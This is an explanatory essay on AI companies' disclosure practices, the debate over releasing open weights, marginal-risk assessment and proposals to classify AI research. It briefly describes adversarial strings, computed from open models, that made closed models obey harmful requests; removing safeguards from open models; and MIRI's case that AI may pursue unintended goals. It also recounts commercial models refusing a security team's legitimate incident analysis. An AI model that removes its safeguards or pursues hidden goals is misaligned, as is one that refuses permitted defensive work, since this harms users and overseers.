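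Publishing can also make a company's own tools the standard. Meta released PyTorch, its software for building and training neural networks, in 2017, and most AI researchers now use it. Outsiders find its bugs and write extensions for it, and new employees arrive at Meta already knowing how it works. In November 2024, Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Publishing the protocol revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude, and the protocol became more useful to Anthropic as more companies supported it.

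Developers who are behind have the least to lose by publishing their methods, because the leader already has methods at least as good. A detailed paper also brings a less famous laboratory attention, users and outside improvements. This helps explain why Meta stayed open after OpenAI and Google stopped describing how their models work, and why several Chinese companies have published so much. By the same reasoning, such a company may stop publishing once it catches up. Bostrom warned that developers who promise openness can withdraw it at any time.

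### How much has disclosure fallen?

The longest-running measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.) The researchers award a company points for each item on a list that it has made public, such as how much computing it used. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and the average dropped to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

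Some of the drop comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, all of which scored below the 2024 average. In 2024 every company submitted a report on its own practices, and many revealed new information. In 2025 the researchers had to gather public information themselves for six of the 13 companies. A low score can therefore mean that a company didn't take part rather than that it became more secretive.

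However, the same companies also scored lower than before. The French developer Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. AI21 Labs, otherwise one of the top scorers, is the clearest case of a company withholding information it used to disclose. In 2024 it reported its model's training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Meta's decline doesn't fit the idea that developers publish when they are behind, because few people thought Meta led the field in 2025.

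The index covers much more than secrecy about methods, including where the data came from, the company's rules for users and the model's effects on the economy. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, even though all three release weights and DeepSeek's technical reports explain its methods in unusual detail. A developer can show competitors how to build a model while disclosing very little to the public about its data or its users.

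*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the complete download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Annotators examined the 200 most popular models of each week, 2,875 in all. Models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, models without this disclosure were downloaded more than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

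These figures depend on the choices of users as well as developers. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify or compare texts and images, and the average model had only 217 million weights. Users have since moved to much larger models that generate text, images and video. The developers of those models have more reason to hide their data, because they face stronger competition and lawsuits over copyright. The percentage could have fallen this far without any developer changing its policy.

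Loisel and colleagues counted published papers from 1998 to 2025 and found that 166 of their 317 companies had never led one. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI received 39.4% of the citations, followed by Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, with 26.6%. Only eight people at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, had written five or more papers.

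The study shows that most valuable AI start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature, but it doesn't track change over time, so it can't show that they used to contribute more. It also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work. It covers only start-ups, so it excludes Google and Meta, whose researchers have published far more.

AI papers as a whole have become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, and the researchers checked a random sample of 160 by hand. The conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Over that period, the share of papers reporting experiments that had open code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. The method counts a link to code as open code without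 testing whether the code is complete or works, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Coakley and colleagues also found that the share of papers with at least one author from industry has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Over the same period, industry papers began to document their experiments better than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, so they lose little by including the code. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The number of industry papers may not have fallen, given how fast the conferences grew.

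This is consistent with what Daniel Zhang, who works on AI policy at Stanford, told Albergotti in 2024: large technology companies still published many papers, but the papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Counting papers can't show how much companies withhold, since that would require a list of what they discovered but didn't publish. The best evidence is still what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have said or told their staff. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described private research as one of the things slowing the exchange of ideas in the field.

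### World models

Some researchers think that language models will give way to world models, which learn how physical scenes change and could control robots or generate explorable 3D environments. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported that the companies building them were secretive, mainly about their products, according to the summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Michael Rabbat of AMI Labs, a Paris start-up, said the company was still researching and building and would not discuss product plans. Even the head of Physicl, which supplies data to such companies, didn't know what they were making with it. The world model companies hoped to avoid attracting competitors while their work was at an early stage.

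Their technical work is more open than this suggests. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers open source essential to progress in AI, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes publishing research as part of the company's strategy. Meta had already published V-JEPA, a design of this kind, in February 2024, while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. Tencent released its HY-World 2.0 as open source, and Nvidia made a world model available only to researchers, as Mint's *Bots in the real world* reports. Neither Tencent nor Nvidia depends on selling access to a world model, so they can share one without much harm to their main businesses, and AMI Labs has no product to protect yet.

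## 2023 to 2024: the case for and against open weights

Early in 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone leaked the weights, and by March anyone could download them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recounts that two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about how the company had released the model. In July Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

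Training a model like Llama 2 costs far more than running it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, estimates that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model. Anyone else could run it on two rented chips for about $4 an hour, which both a small university and a gang of fraudsters could afford.

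### Arguments for release

People who download a model can study it without asking its developer. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a 2022 study that simulated an online community, including toxic posts that most closed models would refuse to write. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas the provider of a closed model may have retired it by then. In 2023 researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, so the research exposed a weakness in closed models but also showed attackers how to exploit it.

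Seger and colleagues reply that much of this research doesn't need public weights. Researchers can use an API to test how a model answers questions. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, does need nearly full access, but in 2023 its methods were too immature for the largest models. Answering other questions, such as whether a model has amplified a bias, requires the training data as well as the weights.

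Supporters of open weights also expect more competition. A start-up that adapts Llama 2 avoids the cost of training it, which Kapoor and colleagues put at about $6 million for the whole family of models. It can also switch hosting companies if one raises its prices. But open weights don't increase the small number of companies that make AI chips. Closed developers also use conversations with users to improve their products, while developers of open models see few of these conversations. Seger and colleagues add that Meta gains from outsiders' work on Llama, much as it does with PyTorch. Open weights may therefore strengthen the large company that trained the model as well as help small companies that build applications.

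A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. This is a strong argument for small models and a weaker one for the largest. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares two open-weight models of very different sizes. The smaller of the two that OpenAI released in 2025 needs 16 gigabytes of memory, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3. Most hospitals would have to rent those chips from a cloud company and trust it with the records.

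Open weights help poorer institutions because they can adapt a model they could never have trained. Developers in Thailand, for example, built a Thai language model called Typhoon this way. Seger and colleagues answer that people can benefit from a model without having a copy. If a system that discovers drugs could also design poisons, one trusted laboratory could run it and share the medicines. But that laboratory would decide which diseases to work on, and its priorities might differ from those of a poor country.

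The last argument for release is that closed models concentrate power, because the developer alone decides what the model will and won't do for everyone who uses it. Anyone can change an open model. Seger and colleagues object that "democratising AI" can mean letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it or govern it. In their view, open weights do the most for development and the least for governance. The public had no more say in Meta's decision to release Llama 2 than in OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4 closed.

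### Arguments against release

Users can usually remove a developer's safeguards from a model with open weights. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022 with a filter against sexual content. Users could remove the filter by deleting one line of code, and pornographic images of real people soon spread online. The company instead removed sexual content from the training data for later versions. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and it can teach a model dangerous new skills, although teaching new skills takes expertise and a suitable dataset.

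The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users bypass them with cleverly worded prompts, and customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API can weaken its refusals. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But the provider of a closed model can block known tricks and ban customers, while the developer of an open model can do neither.

The developer of an open model also can't see what people do with it. A company that hosts the model for others can watch for misuse, but nobody can watch a person who runs it at home. How much this matters depends on how well monitoring works. If a customer asks a closed model to find security flaws in code, the provider often can't tell whether the customer wants to fix them or exploit them. Monitoring also takes away the privacy that makes open models attractive to hospitals.

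Nobody can recall copies of a model once its weights are released, and users have less reason to install a safety update than an ordinary software patch. A patch usually makes a program work better for its owner, while a safety update often removes an ability, so the people who most want that ability will keep the old version. An old model that helps with an attack doesn't get worse at it, even after better models eventually replace it for most purposes. Supporters of release have no good direct reply to this, so they have to argue that the harm will be small or that defences will improve in time.

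The final argument for restricting open weights is that they help rival countries. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that restrictions could stop "countries of concern" from building on American models. But if other countries that can build such models don't restrict them, the risks remain whatever the United States does. Restrictions might also drive researchers and investment abroad. The argument is therefore strong only while the country that restricts its models has a clear lead.

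Some of these objections apply less to published methods than to weights. A paper about an architecture contains no safeguards to remove, and there is no use to monitor until somebody trains a model based on it. But a paper is as hard to recall as weights are, and it can also help rivals.

### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger and colleagues thought open release had done more good than harm so far. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish, but they expected some models in the near future to be, at least at first. They wrote that before publishing weights, a developer should test what a malicious person could do by fine-tuning them, because tests of the original model would miss that. They also wanted governments to enforce such assessments when the stakes were high enough, for example through licences or by making developers liable for foreseeable harm.

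Most of their paper is about whether people could get the benefits of openness in some other way. For outside scrutiny, they suggest giving auditors and academics deeper access than ordinary customers have, through either a special research API or a gated download, in which the developer sends the weights only to people it has vetted. A developer can also pay the public for reports of safety problems. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for prizes worth $20,000 in total, though few described a problem that its own testers had missed.

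Outsiders could build new applications by writing plug-ins that connect a closed model to other services, and the developer could check each one. Governments or companies could offer very large prizes for safety research. Seger and colleagues suggest spreading power through citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, company boards that represent the public, and taxes that redistribute the profits.

Seger and colleagues admit several problems with these substitutes. A developer that picks its own auditors can pick friendly ones. Academics may not know what access to ask for, because the developer has no reason to tell them everything it knows or suspects about its model. The paper suggests that an independent body should decide who gets access.

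Weights can leak even when downloads are gated, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Seger and colleagues expected more such leaks, and recommended careful vetting and a hidden fingerprint in each copy. A fingerprint could identify who leaked the weights, but it wouldn't reverse the leak.

The proposals for sharing power are even less of a replacement. A citizens' assembly could give the public a real say, which open weights don't, but no company has to hold one or obey it. Anyone who gave up open weights in 2023 in exchange for these reforms would have received little, because most of the reforms didn't exist. The case for substitutes is strongest for research access, because a company can grant much of what scientists need whenever it chooses.

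### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, thought that much of the disagreement came from incomplete comparisons. They argued for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Evidence that an open model can help a criminal doesn't establish marginal risk if the criminal could get the same help from a search engine or a closed model.

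An open model could give accurate information about viruses that could be used as biological weapons, but so could the internet. The model's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond that. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and OpenAI each published a study that found no significant advantage for people who had a language model and internet access over people who had internet access alone. Anthropic had been more worried the year before. After biosecurity experts tested its model Claude, the company said that the effect was probably small but could become serious within two or three years. These findings are compatible, because a test of marginal risk applies only to the models tested.

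Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. They work through the example of attackers who use an open model to find flaws in software automatically:

1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or governments. They would give the model a program's code and ask it for weaknesses they could exploit.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already have free tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks. They need only one flaw that works, while the defender has to deal with all of them.
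3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software owners can run the same tools on their own code first. They also add several layers of protection, so that a single flaw doesn't let an attacker in, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded in using an open model this way. Criminals advertised such tools on the dark web, but it was unclear whether they ran on open models.
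5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use language models too. Google, for example, had used them to extend a popular fuzzer. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The assessment assumes that defenders will keep having better tools than attackers and will actually use them. It also assumes that more capable models won't change the balance much.

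"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that open models posed little cybersecurity risk beyond that of closed models and existing tools. Models have become far better at finding software flaws since then, so the paper's evidence on this added risk is out of date and its assumptions need testing again.

The same steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these in Photoshop, but an open image model lets someone with no skill do it. A user can fine-tune the model on photographs of one person and run it on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, clear cases of harm and few good defences. A single judgement about open models would therefore be wrong for one of the two threats.

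Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six-step test and found six of the studies incomplete. As they say, this shows only that those studies, taken alone, hadn't demonstrated an increase in risk, not that the risks were low. A developer who treats missing evidence as evidence of safety is misusing the test.

The result of the test also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 10% easier than the previous one did. Each release adds little compared with the last, but after seven releases the attack is almost twice as easy (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). An assessor who compares each release with a world that has no open models, as the second and third steps require, would notice the cumulative increase. A developer could easily choose a more convenient comparison, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it compared GPT-2 with models that others could already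 train.

Even a complete risk assessment doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and can't cover misuse that nobody has thought of.

### The US government chooses to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report covers models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

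NTIA considered whether the government should restrict, monitor or promote open-weight models. It recommended monitoring because the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It also used marginal risk as its standard, so that the government wouldn't treat open models more strictly than equally dangerous closed ones.

The recommendation came with conditions. The government should support research into what models can do, compel audits and disclosures if necessary, and decide in advance which signs of danger to look for. It should consider intervening once certain thresholds are crossed "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit" (quoted in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*). The word "substantially" makes this a demanding standard, since NTIA would not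 have restricted the weights if the risks were only slightly greater than the benefits.

NTIA also wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability a year before any open model does, officials have a year to prepare defences or write a rule. That time shrinks as open developers catch up. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the delay for cyber abilities at four to seven months.

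NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model, which is the main weakness of its plan. That could still be early enough to restrict a closed model, but if its weights were already public, a restriction would only prevent the next release.

A restriction on only the largest open models also wouldn't cover some that are already used to cause harm. People make AI-generated child abuse images with open models that have fewer than 10 billion weights, too small to meet the definition that NTIA was working with.

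### Who does secrecy delay?

Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers in 2020 to ask whether attackers would get a method anyway. Commey turns this question into a mathematical model with three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals; defenders, such as the many people who maintain software; and opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

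If a developer withholds its weights, groups of attackers and defenders may still obtain an adequate substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through an intermediary or downloading a similar foreign model. Commey assumes that each group's chance of obtaining a substitute stays constant over time, and calls it the acquisition rate, λ. The group's average wait is then 1/λ years, and the probability that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

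Proposition 1 compares how much time the groups spend with a substitute while the developer withholds the model. A group's expected access time is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

where ρ is a discount rate that makes later years count for less. A group with a higher acquisition rate always has more access time. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

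Proposition 2 gives the expected capability that a release adds for each group at a chosen date:

ΔC = q · e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. A release helps only people who would otherwise still have been without a substitute, so its effect shrinks as time passes. If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), the release adds the following after one year:

- 0.39 for sophisticated attackers, who had a 61% chance of having a substitute anyway
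- 0.50 for defenders, who had a 50% chance
- nearly 1 for opportunists, who had almost no chance

If a model is equally useful to both sides, releasing it helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, which seems to favor release. Commey's baseline makes the model somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which narrows the gap, with gains of 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Attackers would gain more if the model were over 28% more useful to them than to defenders. They would also gain more if defenders found substitutes faster. With substitution rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders.

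The opportunists are a bigger problem for the case for release. Assume again that the release is equally useful to each group, and that a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated attackers. The release then has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 before counting the opportunists, whose gain is nearly 1. If a unit of capability does more than about a ninth as much harm with opportunists as with sophisticated attackers, the release makes security worse. Any loss that lasts because nobody can recall the weights would make the result worse still. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of privacy, competition and research, which favor release.

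Commey's full comparison includes these benefits and losses, and ranks four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights. Under a defender-first window, the developer gives selected defenders the model early and publishes it later. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or almost none. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards but that many opportunists won't. The table shows each policy's baseline score (higher is better) and how often it ranked first across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

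| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations won | When it tends to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Opportunists would do severe harm and attackers find substitutes slowly |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | Opportunists would do a lot of harm, but broad access still helps defence |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Opportunists would do moderate harm and many independent defenders contribute |
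| Open weights with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% | Opportunists would do very little harm |

Each policy is best for some combinations, so the mathematics alone doesn't favour openness or secrecy. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of the combinations and open weights with safeguards in 33.4%. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7%.

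A defender-first window, which gives defenders access before the public release, narrowly ranks first in the baseline case, but it works only if defenders use their head start. Commey calculates the probability that a typical defender installs working protection before the public release and before attackers get a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, that probability is only 11% for a one-year window. A longer window barely helps, because attackers usually have a substitute long before the year ends.

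The case for withholding a model's weights looks weakest when a hostile government already has an equally good model. Withholding them then does not reduce that government's abilities, though it may still deny defenders a useful tool. Only the threat from opportunists, or the risk of some lasting loss, could justify it. By mid-2026 this situation was realistic for some abilities, since Chinese companies had published strong models.

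Nobody has measured the quantities that decide between the policies. Commey chose the baseline numbers for illustration, and lists six things that remain unknown:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain a substitute
- how long defenders need, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many opportunists a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
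- how much extra defensive work broad access would produce, and whether attack or defence is cheaper
- how often the providers of closed models block legitimate defenders

Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, according to a British measurement, but attackers might steal a closed model sooner than that, and defenders might need much longer to put an open one to use.

The last item has one well-documented case. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and the company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then completed the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own ready for work that a hosted model refuses,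 but it did not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards.

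## 2024 to 2026: proposals to classify or ban research on AI methods

Early arguments about marginal risk mostly concerned weights. From mid-2024, some people argued that governments should worry at least as much about methods, because stolen weights give a thief one model, while a better method improves every model trained with it. Some wanted to keep American methods away from China, and others wanted to prevent anyone from discovering new methods at all.

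### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive by about 2027, and much of his urgency came from that date. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

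In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to train it would have done China little good. Weights would become crucial once a model could do AI research, because a thief could use thousands of copies to develop a better one. But the laboratories were already developing the methods for such a model, so he thought methods needed protection years before weights did. He predicted that the most important ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

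He also applied Bostrom's argument about safety and competition to countries, arguing that a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would give the United States time to make a dangerous system safe.

Aschenbrenner described the laboratories' security as terrible. He wrote that thousands of employees knew important secrets, that companies barely checked their backgrounds, and that an outsider could learn a lot at San Francisco parties. US prosecutors had recently charged a Google engineer with stealing AI code, allegedly by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and saving the notes as PDFs.

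Aschenbrenner proposed that companies start with the precautions of a secretive hedge fund and later accept government help. Staff would need security clearances, work in rooms built for classified material, submit to constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. They could go to prison for leaking secrets. Data centres would be disconnected from the internet and guarded like military bases, and the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, would test the defences. Aschenbrenner thought this was feasible because only a few dozen people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough. The measures might slow research by, say, 10%, which no company would accept while its competitors carried on at full speed.

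These rules would bind the employees of a few American companies without stopping any research. They would not cover universities, because Aschenbrenner considered academic work surprisingly irrelevant to progress at the frontier.

### MIRI's case for stopping the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped publishing most of its own results in 2018, and in 2025 it proposed that governments stop other people's research. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its designers intend. Training rewards good behaviour, but the system may develop other goals. If it is also far more capable than people, they expect it to achieve those goals and humanity to die as a result. On this view, a secret method is as dangerous as a published one because the laboratory that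 keeps it secret will still use it.

MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would begin with the United States and China, and each government would have to enforce it at home. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

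A limit on training compute becomes weaker as methods improve. If better methods multiply the value of each operation by g every year, a run of C operations after t years is worth

C · gᵗ

operations with today's methods. With g = 3, a run at the treaty's limit would match GPT-4's compute in less than three years and be worth 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better architectures and training methods, ways to train on ordinary consumer hardware or on computers in many places, and better AI chips. It covers doing the research as well as publishing it, and it applies to professors and hobbyists as well as companies.

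Inspectors can't monitor what people are thinking about as easily as they can count chips. The draft treaty therefore relies on governments to track the people who could do the restricted research, interview them, place auditors in some organisations, protect whistleblowers and punish violations. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a milder, purely American measure, under which agencies could classify dangerous AI research even if private scientists did it. Anyone who published the research would face the same penalties as for publishing other classified information. Scher works at MIRI and helped write the treaty. The paper compares chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science, but it does not endorse classification as a priority.

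### Andreessen's account of the Biden administration

In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast that Biden administration officials had considered classifying the mathematics behind AI. By his account, they told him at meetings that spring that the government would closely control a few large AI companies and that there was no point in funding start-ups. When he objected that universities everywhere taught this mathematics, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics.

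This is one side's account of a private conversation, and Andreessen did not name the officials. He also had reasons to make the administration look bad, since he had backed Donald Trump in the election and his firm invests in AI start-ups. The administration never publicly proposed to classify AI research, and in July 2024 its telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised against restricting even open weights for the time being. An official may still have made the remark, but it is weak evidence of a plan to classify AI research.

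### What a secret method is worth

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how quickly better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. Their best estimate was that the requirement had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, is similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about a factor of four a year. These figures mostly predate the heavy use of AI in AI research, so progress could be faster now.

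Suppose the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, and a company trains one on 100,000 chips in 90 days. A rival whose methods are a year out of date would need 300,000 of the same chips to match it in 90 days, or 270 days with 100,000. A one-year lead in methods is therefore equivalent to having three times as many chips. The table shows the equivalent for other leads, using both ends of Epoch's range.

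| Yearly fall in compute needed | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow) | 1.3 times the chips | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 3-fold | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 5.3-fold (fast) | 2.3 times | 5.3 times | 28 times |

Aschenbrenner claimed that American secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. At the rate of progress he estimated, that would require a lead of two to four years, and he did expect American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The British government found that open models' cyber abilities lagged by four to seven months. Even if outdated methods explained the whole lag, the lead would be worth only 1.4 to 1.9 times the chips, though that is still a lot of money when a data centre costs billions of dollars.

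The calculation wrongly treats progress as smooth and equally useful to everyone. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used small models to test many of the improvements behind Epoch's estimate, and could explain only a small part of the total gain. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. A leaked method of this kind would help a government with a large data centre much more than a university or a criminal gang.

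Some methods also do more than save compute. Aschenbrenner thought that laboratories would soon run out of text to train on, and that more chips would then achieve little without a new kind of training.

### Nuclear research

Supporters of secrecy often cite the atomic bomb. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Nazi Germany could not learn from their results. Niels Bohr insisted that physics must never become secret, and Szilard's first attempt failed within weeks because a French group published its measurements anyway.

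Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, got the same measurement wrong a few months later, and the German project turned to heavy water, which it could never get enough of. Aschenbrenner thinks this error doomed the German bomb. Some historians doubt it mattered that much, because German officials also thought pure graphite was too expensive and never gave the project the factories it needed. The secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, guessed why and wrote to Stalin.

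The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy permanent. It treats information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons as "born secret", or classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Congress loosened the act in 1954 to let companies build power stations, and officials have since declassified a great deal, but the rule is still in force after 80 years.

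The law lasted, but spies had already passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one, largely because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take huge factories to produce. Mark and Scher concede that AI has much lower physical barriers.

Courts have tested the born-secret rule only once, in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked it in March, reasoning that a nuclear war would end free speech. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November. The order lasted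 about six months and ended because it bound one publisher while other people could work out the same facts.

### Public-key cryptography and the Bernstein case

Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI, since it consists of mathematics and code. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate in secret. The next year, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break arms export law. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference himself to spare them the legal risk. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application for an encryption device, but withdrew it within months after protests. The NSA then settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could show it their papers before publication.

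GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, kept its discovery of public-key cryptography completely secret. James Ellis thought of the idea there by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Three researchers at MIT, who knew nothing of this work, found the same method in 1977 and named it RSA, so secrecy had given GCHQ a lead of about four years. GCHQ revealed its work only in 1997.

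The US controls on exporting encryption software lasted until 2000. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. A trial judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licence rule was a prior restraint. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first, so no higher court settled the question. By then strong encryption was available from foreign companies, and American companies complained that the controls were costing them sales.

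### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the methods. The board had no power to order this, but the journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to share the details only with people who needed them.

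They did not find one. Flu experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full, partly because health workers could then look for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses. In March, the board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and voted for publication unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the restriction had lasted about six months. Researchers voluntarily paused this kind of experiment for a year.

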